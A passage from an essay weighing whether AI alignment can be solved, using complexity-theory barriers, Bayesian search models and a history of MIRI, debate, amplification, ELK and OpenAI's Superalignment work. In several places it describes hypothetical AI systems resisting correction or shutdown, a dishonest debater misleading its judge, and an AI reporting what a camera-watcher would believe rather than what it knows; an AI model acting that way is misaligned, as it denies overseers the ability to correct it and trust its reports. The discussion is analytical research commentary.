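| Accepting correction conflicts with pursuing goals | The AI pursues goals consistently in new situations |
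| Many safeguards break at about the same time | Capabilities increase in a sudden jump |

A breakthrough could get around some of these obstacles without affecting others. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals directly, they would no longer have to infer them from its behavior. But Yudkowsky points out that you can discover that a system is planning to kill you and still not know how to build one that isn't. If capabilities rose gradually, developers might meet the problems one at a time, but their ratings would still contain errors.

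Yudkowsky tries to cover the remaining proposals with two categories. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. He thinks this is far too complicated to get right on the first try. The second is to build an AI that wants something else but accepts correction. He compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The machine might learn the exception, but it would probably stop applying it when given sums unlike those in its training.

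This would be a powerful argument if every proposal were clearly of one kind or the other. But an AI could care about people imperfectly and also be fairly willing to take correction, with each tendency making up for some of the other's defects. Yudkowsky would probably answer that a very capable AI would find the cases where both fail. That may be true, but it is an unproven prediction about how such minds work.

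### Barriers in complexity theory

Mathematicians have a much more exact way of showing that a whole family of approaches will fail. Their best-known examples concern P versus NP, the central open question about what computers can do efficiently. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time even as the problems get larger. NP is the set of those whose proposed solutions it can check in a reasonable time. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but may be hard to find. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most experts think it isn't.

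In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered what would happen if every computer could consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers some fixed type of question. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP the same and another that makes them different. Many proof techniques known at the time work the same way whichever oracle you add. A proof that used only those techniques would have to give the same answer for both oracles, so it can't settle whether P equals NP. Researchers call this barrier *relativization*.

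Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in the 1990s, called *natural proofs*. A common strategy was to look for a simple property that most hard problems have and no easy problem has. They showed that if such a property is easy enough to recognize, it could also be used to break some of the codes that cryptographers believe to be secure. The barrier therefore holds only if those codes are secure.

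The barriers show that a proof has to use something these techniques ignore. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the set of problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy machine can convince a weaker one of the solution by answering random questions. PSPACE is the set that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already found an oracle that makes the two sets different, so no technique that ignores oracles could have proved them equal. Some researchers had taken the oracle result as a sign that IP and PSPACE were different.

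The proof worked by translating logical formulas into algebra and testing the resulting equations with numbers that have no logical meaning. This requires access to the formula's structure, but an oracle gives only answers. Researchers therefore got around a real barrier within a few years of Fortnow and Sipser's result. But in 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson identified a similar barrier, *algebrization*, which means that the algebraic technique can't settle P versus NP either, even when combined with the older ones.

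Optimists about alignment can cite this history because experts read too much into a barrier that a new technique then got past, though pessimists can reply that getting past it wasn't enough to solve the larger problem. Most alignment obstacles are also less precisely defined than relativization. A mathematician can usually say whether a technique is subject to relativization, but critics and supporters of a new alignment method often can't agree whether a familiar obstacle applies to it. The theorems about maximizing a single reward come closest to that precision, but they cover much less than *AGI Ruin* does.

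### When nobody finds an alternative

Sometimes researchers search for a long time, find nothing, and can't explain why. Even that can be some evidence that there is little to find, as Dawid and colleagues argued about the Higgs particle with their No Alternatives Argument.

The same reasoning applies to solutions. If capable people look for an alignment method and find none, it becomes more likely that few or none exist. In physics, though, the failure supports an existing theory, while alignment researchers have no accepted method that a failed search could support.

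The argument's weak point is that the search may have failed because the researchers were bad at searching. Suppose you think solutions are equally likely to be common or rare, and the researchers are equally likely to be good or bad at finding them. Good researchers would fail 10% of the time if solutions are common and 90% of the time if they are rare. Bad researchers would fail 90% of the time if solutions are common and always if they are rare. After a failure, the probability that solutions are rare rises from 50% to about 66%, and so does the probability that the researchers are bad at finding them.

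Evidence about the researchers' ability can help distinguish the two explanations. The failure would raise the probability that solutions are rare to about 87% if you had been 95% sure beforehand that the researchers were good, but only to about 54% if you had been 95% sure that they were bad. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, finds such evidence in a field's track record. If physicists in a field have often been right about theories that seemed to have no alternatives, they are probably good at noticing alternatives.

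Alignment researchers have no such record for very capable systems. That matters because other philosophers have questioned how much the no-alternatives argument can show even in physics. Tushar Menon objected that it significantly supports a theory only if you start with implausible probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. Even if that is right, it doesn't help much in a field that has yet to solve its main problem.

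Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, pointed out that the original argument also assumes that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is, and proved a more general version of the theorem. This seems important for alignment, because a harder problem may well have fewer solutions and also make them harder to find. Failure would then be evidence of both, and it would be difficult to tell how much each contributed.

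### Claims that alignment is impossible

Some people go further than Yudkowsky and argue that nobody could ever align a very capable AI. They point out that researchers have spent decades and sometimes centuries on problems that turned out to have no solution. They also argue that engineers hear mostly about solved problems, which makes the typical problem look more solvable than it is. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that alignment in particular is impossible.

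A proof that alignment is impossible would have to define alignment precisely, describe every AI system people could build, and show that none of them qualifies. It would also have to require the AI to do something useful, since an AI that does nothing is safe. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that a sponge is very safe but won't stop anyone from building a lethal AI.

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 shows that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it has some particular kind of behavior. That rules out a universal safety checker, but developers only need to build one system that they can check. Programmers have already proved that some specially designed software behaves as they intended. Nobody knows whether developers can build a very capable AI that they can check, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

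Other arguments concern whether an AI that runs forever, rewrites its own code and acts throughout the world can be guaranteed never to harm anyone. Such a guarantee may well be impossible, but it is close to the strictest standards anyone has proposed for alignment and far beyond what Carlsmith or Yudkowsky asks for. A proof that permanent safety is impossible would not show whether people could keep control for the first few decades.

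Famous impossibility proofs have similar limits. Nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but it can be done with two marks on the ruler. Nobody can write a general formula for equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots, but a computer can approximate the solutions as accurately as anyone needs. In each case, people could get most of what they wanted by relaxing a requirement. The same might be true of an impossibility proof about alignment, although relaxing the wrong safety requirement could be fatal.

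No impossibility proof for alignment has won general acceptance. Researchers don't agree on what they would have to prove impossible, and nobody has a mathematical description of all the AI systems that people might build. The same vagueness prevents anyone from proving that a method exists, so the lack of an impossibility proof isn't evidence that alignment is possible. But without one, pessimists have to rely on weaker obstacles, which could turn out to have exceptions.

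### The danger of dismissing ideas too soon

Some researchers worry that critics reject alignment ideas for not being guaranteed to work, when they should ask whether the ideas are guaranteed to fail. Almost any early idea has a flaw that someone can quickly find. If everyone then abandons it, researchers may end up with many half-developed ideas and the false impression that they have refuted them all. An optimist might add that critics have little experimental evidence about very capable AI, so their explanations of why an idea would fail could easily be wrong.

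Critics reply that a plan for such an unfamiliar technology will certainly run into surprises, so a plan that works only without them is useless. They say that inventors often dismiss an objection by calling its example unlikely, when the critic meant it to illustrate a much larger class of failures. People also often know more than they think before anyone runs an experiment. For example, they can tell without a trial that a new bridge design will fall down if nothing supports the middle.

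Whether to abandon an idea depends largely on what the critic has found. If an agent's incentives make it resist shutdown, adjusting the numbers may not help, and people are right to stop working on that design. If the critic has only imagined one way the idea could go wrong, it makes more sense to let a few people continue.

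## How far should a run of failures lower the probability of success?

For most failed attempts at alignment, no theorem explains the failure. Often a project stopped making progress, and outsiders learned only that it hadn't worked. How much such a failure should lower the odds for the next attempt depends on what you assume about the search. Several simple models with invented numbers show how much those assumptions matter.

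### A letter in a desk

Suppose you are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. You search one drawer after another and find nothing.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) used this problem in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* to study how people reason about searches. They distinguish long-term hope, the probability that the letter is in the desk at all, from short-term hope, the probability that it is in the next drawer.

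You can work out both by treating "somewhere else" as two more drawers that you can't open. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten places. After *k* empty drawers, 10 − *k* places remain, and 8 − *k* of them are drawers you can still search:

long-term hope = (8 − k) / (10 − k)

short-term hope = 1 / (10 − k)

| Empty drawers so far | Long-term hope | Short-term hope |
|---|---|---|
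| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Bayes' rule gives the same pattern for any number of drawers *n* and any starting probability *p*. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first *k* drawers are empty is (n − k)/n, and if it isn't, they are certain to be empty. Long-term hope is therefore p(n − k)/(n − pk), and short-term hope is p/(n − pk).

With each empty drawer, you should become less confident of finding the letter at all but more confident of finding it in the next drawer. Similarly, one alignment researcher could think the next idea has a better chance than the last one did, while another thinks the whole project looks less promising than before, and both could be right.

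The later drawers were no better places to look than the earlier ones, even though short-term hope rises during the search. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from a Graham Greene novel where a host invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. But if there is a 50% chance that the bomb exists, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12 risk before anyone pulls a cracker. The last guest faces a higher risk if her turn comes, but she gets a turn only if the first five crackers are harmless.

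Short-term hope rises fastest for people who were certain from the start. In one story, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each bust he smashes without finding the pearl raises the chance that it is in the next one, while his long-term hope stays at 100%. Somebody equally certain that one of six alignment methods must work could treat every failure as progress, but anyone less certain also has to consider that none of them will work.

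The desk also has a short, complete list of places to look. If it had a thousand drawers, finding eight empty would lower long-term hope only from 80% to 79.9%, and short-term hope would stay at about 0.08%. Some optimists believe alignment is like this larger desk because they think researchers have tried very few of the possible approaches.

People also usually search the most likely places first, which can make short-term hope fall as they fail. Suppose the letter has a 40% chance of being in the top drawer, 20% in the second, 8% in the third and 4% in the fourth, with the remaining 8% of the desk's 80% spread over the other four drawers. As you search down from the top and find nothing, the chance that the next drawer holds the letter falls from 40% to 33%, then 20%, then 12.5%. Alignment researchers presumably also began with the ideas that seemed most promising, though they may have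 misjudged them.

### How people get the desk wrong

Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school students in Massachusetts. Each student answered one problem about the desk and one about a late-night bus. In the bus problem, 60% of the city's routes are still running, and a bus that is running is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute periods before midnight. For each student, one of the two problems concerned long-term hope and the other short-term hope. Students gave probabilities in one problem and said only whether the probabilities had risen or fallen in the other.

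Of the 61 students, 35 saw that long-term hope falls and 27 saw that short-term hope rises, but only 12 got both right, and no student gave a correct set of numbers.

About two thirds of the answers assumed that some probability stays fixed. Some students thought long-term hope never changes. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from long-term hope for every empty one, which made them too pessimistic. After seven empty drawers, they put long-term hope at 10% instead of 33%.

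The researchers suspect that the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its color, when it depends on what the searcher knows. An introductory statistics course may have made this worse. Students learn there that past coin flips don't affect the next one, and some apparently concluded that they should also ignore past results when searching the desk.

Making the missing possibilities visible helped. The researchers drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, which doesn't change the arithmetic. In one survey, 18 of 54 students solved this version. In a second, 109 students in Jerusalem each answered a long-term and a short-term version, and 56% of the answers were correct. All 163 students then tried the original bus problem, and none solved it.

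These were students answering on paper, so the results don't show that alignment researchers make the same mistakes. But it is easy to imagine an optimist about alignment who never lowers their estimate after a failure, or a pessimist who lowers it by the same amount each time without checking how much of the search space the failed attempt covered.

### A hundred failed attempts

Falk and colleagues also imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has already opened and picks one at random each time. If the letter is in the desk, each search has the same 1 in 8 chance of finding it. In this kind of search, each failure lowers both long-term and short-term hope. After seven failures, her short-term hope has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. Her long-term hope is about 61%, higher than a careful searcher's 33%, because she has probably opened some drawers more than once.

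The professor's search is an example of a more general model. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the problem has a solution of the kind people are looking for. If it does, each serious attempt finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ if there is a solution, and with certainty if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a solution exists after *n* failures is

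p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

In the table, the starting odds are even and a hundred attempts have failed. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the next hundred succeeds, if they are just as good as the first hundred.

| Success chance per attempt, if a solution exists | Chance that a solution exists after 100 failures | Chance that the next 100 attempts find one |
|---|---|---|
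| 0.1% | 47.5% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 27% | 17% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A hundred failures can therefore be almost worthless as evidence or practically conclusive, depending on *q*, so an estimate of *q* matters more than the number of failures.

If *q* is very small, the chance that a solution exists stays close to 50%, but, as with the small-field argument, more work of the same kind is unlikely to find it. If *q* is large, a solution almost certainly doesn't exist. The next hundred attempts are most likely to succeed if *q* is somewhere in between, but even then their chance of success is at most about 17%, and being unsure of *q* doesn't raise that maximum.

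The highest reasonable estimate depends on how likely a solution seemed at the start. Someone who was initially 80% sure that a solution existed could put the chance of success in the next hundred attempts as high as 38%. To go higher, they would need to have started out more confident, or to expect the coming attempts to be better or more numerous than the past ones.

Real attempts also differ in quality. The formula still works if you replace (1 − q)ⁿ with the product of each attempt's own chance of failing. Suppose ten serious attempts each had a 5% chance of finding a solution if one exists, and ninety half-hearted attempts each had a 0.1% chance. The ten serious attempts' failure lowers the probability that a solution exists from 50% to 37%, and the other ninety failures lower it only from 37% to 35%.

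A long run of failures can rule out a high success rate but does little to distinguish between low ones. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a hundred failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, they would happen about 90% of the time, and with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, about 99.99% of the time. The failures therefore hardly show whether a few thousand attempts would probably solve the problem or whether it is hopeless in practice.

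### Attempts that fail together

The formula treats every attempt as independent, but a hundred alignment projects may share the same few ideas. Suppose they test only five different ideas, and projects that share an idea all succeed or fail together. The *effective number of attempts* is then five. If each idea has a 10% chance of working when a solution exists, five failures lower the probability that a solution exists from 50% to 37%, whereas a hundred independent failures lower it to almost zero.

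Shared mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose that, if a solution exists, there is a 50% chance that everyone in the field has made a mistake that dooms all of their attempts. Otherwise, each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. A hundred failures would then lower the probability that a solution exists from 50% to about 33%. Without the risk of a shared mistake, seven failures would lower it further than that. Even a thousand failures would leave it at about 33%, because additional failures can't help us distinguish between a shared mistake and the absence of a solution.

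This is good news only for people who plan to look elsewhere, because if a solution does exist after so many failures, the field's present approach almost certainly can't find it.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a weaker connection between attempts. Each approach is either sound or flawed, independently of the others. But nobody knows whether the problem is easy or hard, and even a sound approach takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard.

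Suppose that every approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A serious attempt with a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. The first approach has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 20% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 15% chance. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, even though nobody has learned anything specific about the next approach.

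After the first approach fails, the chance that it is sound is 33%. When a second approach fails as well, that chance rises to 38%, because a hard problem would explain how a sound approach could have failed. But the chance that another attempt with the first approach would work falls slightly, from 6.0% to 5.6%.

In Wu's model, thinking up new approaches takes effort, and the best strategy alternates between trying new ones and going back to old ones. If everyone knew how hard the problem was, it would never make sense to return to a dropped approach. The model gives alignment researchers some reason to revisit ideas that stalled, though not ones that have been refuted.

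The model also shows why years of work on one idea may reveal little about other ideas. With the same numbers, the first failure raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 63%. But if twenty attempts with the same approach all fail, that chance falls back to about 53%. By then the approach is about 94% likely to be flawed, and failures with a flawed approach are not evidence of how hard the problem is.

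### When nobody knows how much work is needed

It is hard to say what counts as one attempt. A weekend project and a ten-year research program can't count equally, so it may be better to measure effort instead, for example in person-years (one person working full-time for a year).

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model of this kind in 2014 for problems such as nuclear fusion, unproven mathematical conjectures and writing down a precise description of human values. In his model, each problem remains unsolved until the total effort spent on it reaches some threshold. Nobody knows in advance, even roughly, where that threshold is.

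If you have no idea how much effort a breakthrough will take, you might suppose that each doubling of effort is equally likely to produce it. Going from 100 to 200 person-years is then as likely to succeed as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* distribution because it is flat on a logarithmic scale.

Let *E* be the effort so far and *M* the most that a solution could require. Since the work hasn't succeeded yet, the threshold must lie somewhere between *E* and *M*. The distance between them on the logarithmic scale is ln(M/E), where ln is the natural logarithm, and doubling the effort covers ln 2 of that distance. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is therefore

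ln 2 / ln(M/E)

| Most effort a solution could need | Chance of success in the next doubling |
|---|---|
| 10 times the effort so far | 30% |
| 100 times | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 10% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% |

Nobody can estimate *M* with any precision, but even a large error in it doesn't change the answer much. Raising *M* from a thousand to a million times the effort so far only halves the chance of success.

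This is the desk problem, except that each drawer takes as much work to search as all the earlier ones combined. When one doubling fails, the next has a slightly better chance of success. If *M* was a thousand times the effort so far, the chance rises from 10% to 11%. But the new doubling requires twice as much work as the last, so each extra person-year is less likely to bring success. The chance per person-year starts to rise only when the total effort gets within a factor of about 2.7 of *M*.

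If the number of researchers in a field stays constant, each doubling therefore takes longer than the last. A field that has worked for ten years needs ten more for the next doubling and twenty for the one after that. If the number of researchers grows quickly, doublings can come much sooner. When a problem has a deadline, the chance of solving it in time depends heavily on how many doublings happen before then.

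The formula also assumes that some amount of effort up to *M* would be enough. If you are only 60% sure of that after considering the failures so far, the probability is 0.6 times the formula's answer, so a 10% chance becomes 6%.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same model to warn against relying on a single best guess of how much work a problem needs, and gives AI alignment as an example. Suppose researchers will spend 1,000 person-years on a problem without you, and you could help raise the total to 2,000. If your best guess is that a solution needs 1,500, your help seems decisive. But if your uncertainty stretches from 10 person-years to 100,000, the extra effort adds only about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, judged before anyone has started work. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting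 that you probably won't make the difference but that a small chance of doing so may still justify the effort.

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for problems so poorly understood that no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30% likely to contain the true difficulty. It works badly when people know more. If part of the job is a long routine task, the problem can't be solved until somebody finishes that task. If a slow but reliable method exists, the problem will very likely be solved by the time that method finishes. People can also sometimes see that they are nowhere near a solution, and then the next hundred dollars' worth of work has almost no chance of succeeding, whatever probability the formula gives.

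A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the essay that presented the threshold model, asked whether technical progress is really all or nothing. This is a reasonable objection for alignment, since a method that works on somewhat more capable systems would be valuable even if it failed on superintelligent ones. The model fits a breakthrough better than alignment research as a whole, but even a breakthrough usually follows some visible partial progress.

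### Laplace's rule of succession

Forecasters often use an older formula for events that have never happened. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* says that after *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After *n* failures and no successes, it is 1/(n + 2).

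Laplace started by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after *n* failures, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied the rule to the arrival of AGI, counting 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research began as a field, to 2020. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance within the following 16 years. Davidson considers these figures too high because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, but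 ambitious research projects very rarely succeed that fast.

In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson says he listed some of the best examples of quick technological progress. Even in those examples, reaching a milestone took more than fifty years on average, and the list leaves out all the projects that failed.

The rule's answer also depends on what you count as a trial. If Davidson had counted months instead of years, the chance of AGI in the first ten years would have risen from 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67%, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

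A recommended version of Laplace's rule doesn't depend on how you divide up the time. If a search has failed for a period *T*, the probability that it will keep failing for a further period *t* is 1/(1 + t/T). Setting *t* = *T* gives a 50% chance of success by the time the search has lasted twice as long, however long it has already lasted.

That is extremely optimistic for a hard problem. In the log-uniform model, you get 50% only if a solution can't require more than four times the effort so far. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version gives poor guidance when people have good reason to expect a long wait and haven't been watching for long. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment, so a forecaster who uses this rule needs a reason to think the problem is fairly easy.

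Davidson's own solution is to choose a more realistic chance of success for the first trial. In the version he prefers, if that chance is 1/*N*, the chance for the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). With *N* = 300, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of success over the next 16 years is about 4%. People who expected a long search learn little from a short run of failures. In this framework, anyone who thinks success is very unlikely must therefore have expected the problem to be hard from the start or have other evidence, such as obstacles that apply to most of the remaining approaches.

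All these versions of the rule imply that success will come eventually if people keep trying, even though the problem may be impossible. Davidson accounts for this by assigning some probability, 10% in his central estimate, to nobody ever being able to build AGI. A forecaster could do the same for alignment, and should then raise that probability a little after each further failure.

### When failure makes the remaining ideas look better

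*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) describes a search in which a rational researcher never gives up. Its example is the search for how malaria spreads. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers could look for it in soil, in water, or in animals such as birds and mosquitoes. Failing to find it in soil might have meant that their methods couldn't detect it anywhere. But if the methods worked and the parasite lived in only one of those places, the failure made the others more likely. In 1897, Ronald Ross showed that mosquitoes carry it.

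In one model, a researcher can choose from an endless range of projects, with no upper limit on the cost of examining one. There is some probability that exactly one project will work, and otherwise none will. The researcher starts with the cheapest.

Suppose that probability is 80% and the researcher has examined half of the projects without success. The chance that at least one project works has then fallen to 67%, as with the desk after four empty drawers. But the chance of finding a working project in any given unexamined hundredth of the projects has risen from 0.8% to 1.3%.

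Benkert and Letina prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before it succeeds. If the researcher planned to stop somewhere, the last project would be only just worth its cost. Once it failed, the next project would cost almost exactly the same but be slightly more likely to work, so it would be worth examining too. Since there may be no working project, the search could go on forever, although the researcher would examine fewer and fewer projects at a time as they became more expensive.

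Economists usually get the opposite result. In the standard models, a researcher works on a single project that may be good or bad. Each failure makes it look worse, and eventually the researcher quits. Benkert and Letina reverse this by assuming that *at most one* project can work. A failure then rules out one candidate and makes each of the others likelier. Other assumptions about how approaches are related lead to other results:

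| How approaches are related | Effect of one failure on an untried approach |
|---|---|
| At most one of them can work | Its chance rises |
| Each works or fails independently, with known odds | Its chance stays the same |
| All of them depend on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows | Its chance falls |
| They share the obstacle that caused the failure | Its chance may fall to almost zero |

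Alignment doesn't fit the first row very well. Nobody has shown that only one method could work, and several different ones might. The obstacles that pessimists describe tend to defeat many approaches at once, whereas in Benkert and Letina's model a failed project reveals no flaw in the others. Each failure would be encouraging if both sides agreed on a short list of approaches and had good reason to think that exactly one of them would work, but they have no such list.

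Benkert and Letina warn funders, who sometimes set a date in advance for ending a project, that an outsider may mistake a researcher's persistence for stubbornness when it is a sensible response to what the failures have ruled out. The warning is fair, but their researcher has unlimited time and can slow down as the projects get more expensive. Alignment researchers with a deadline could find that every approach still worth trying would take too long.

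## What has alignment research tried, and what came of it?

To use these models, a forecaster has to know what alignment researchers tried and why they stopped. Only a small share of what they tried was refuted. Researchers gave up some programs because they expected to run out of time, a company closed another after about a year, and several methods have partly worked on current AI models.

### MIRI's mathematics

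MIRI's leaders went from trying to solve alignment to campaigning for governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes that MIRI mostly built a community of people concerned about risks from AI from about 2006 to 2012, began concentrated mathematical research in 2013, and ran a second program with more engineering from 2017 to 2020. The serious technical search therefore lasted closer to ten years than twenty-two.

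MIRI published its first research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. The agenda covers how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should make decisions that others can predict. It also covers how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor too intelligent for it to simulate. A separate part, on agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes, includes the shutdown problem.

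The argument for the agenda was that developers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing it. In a very powerful system, even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

MIRI did make progress on the mathematics. Scott Garrabrant found *logical induction*, a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproven statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and ensures that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at limited risk. MIRI counted this as serious progress on two or perhaps three of its main problems.

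Nobody managed to connect this work to the AI systems that companies were building. One of MIRI's funders looked for a case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system, and found none. The funder's head of technical AI safety estimated about a 20% chance that this research, even in a mature form, would significantly help people build aligned AI, then lowered the estimate to about 10% because other approaches looked more promising.

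If those estimates were reasonable, failure was the expected outcome, so it is weak evidence against a solution existing. Suppose, generously, that the program had a 20% chance of finding a solution if one existed. Its failure would then lower the probability that a solution exists only from 50% to about 44%.

The 2017 program aimed to build AI on foundations that people could understand. It avoided gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) said that the organization would no longer share its results by default.

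Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this program had "largely failed." He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought MIRI was moving too slowly for the time left before AGI. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

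If MIRI's research failed because it was poorly executed, the failure is almost no evidence about other approaches. If the theory behind it was flawed, the failure counts only against approaches that share the theory. If the problem is inherently difficult, the failure counts against every approach. MIRI's leaders couldn't tell which explanation was right, and outsiders have even less to go on because most of the work is private.

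After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

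MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted it would produce significant results soon enough. That December, MIRI (2024) judged that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster." A year later, MIRI still supported a small amount of its own technical research.

Most of these statements are about time. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and then return to alignment, so they probably don't think the problem is unsolvable. Bourgon doesn't rule out a breakthrough either, though he expects it would come "from an unexpected direction."

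One reader objected to Bourgon's update, guessing that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If this is roughly right, there have been few independent attempts, and MIRI's failures are mainly evidence against one school of thought.

### Helping people judge what they can't check

Paul Christiano and others tried to keep the usual way of training AI but make the human judges better. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones and gives those to AI assistants. Developers train a new AI to match the answers the person and assistants produce together, and that AI becomes the assistant in the next round. If every round works, the AI becomes more capable while its answers still come from human judgment.

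In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas checking a single written argument only works for problems in NP.

When researchers at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest one knew it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. Researchers have since proposed changes to the rules, so this problem counts more against the original design than against debate in general.

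In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, is fairly positive about methods like amplification and debate. He says the basic versions have worked better than he expected, but people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Amplification and debate remain unfinished attempts because there is no AI far more capable than its judges to try them on.

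Christiano's group ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI knows the diamond is gone. Its developers have trained it to answer questions, but only on cases where they could check the answers themselves.

Two kinds of AI would do equally well in that training. One reports what it knows, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces the first kind. It invited proposals from the public, and for every one it found a case in which the method would fail.

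ARC asked for a method that works even in the worst case, so a proposal could fail ARC's test and still work on the AI systems people build. Christiano later moved to a more mathematical project about what counts as a good explanation of an AI's behavior. Critics doubted that this would help because nearly all progress with AI systems has come from experiments. ARC's original search stalled on a technical difficulty but did not show that the goal was impossible.

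### OpenAI's Superalignment team

For a long time, AI companies put very few people on aligning superhuman systems. At one point, about seven of OpenAI's some 400 employees worked on it. In 2023, the company announced a far more ambitious effort called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the problem. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and their plan depended on building an AI that could do alignment research.

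The team's best-known experiment used a weak AI model in place of human supervisors. The researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 on answers from a much older and weaker one, which were often wrong. On language tasks, the strong model did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have done if trained on correct answers. The result was encouraging, but a weak model's mistakes may not resemble those of people supervising a superhuman AI.

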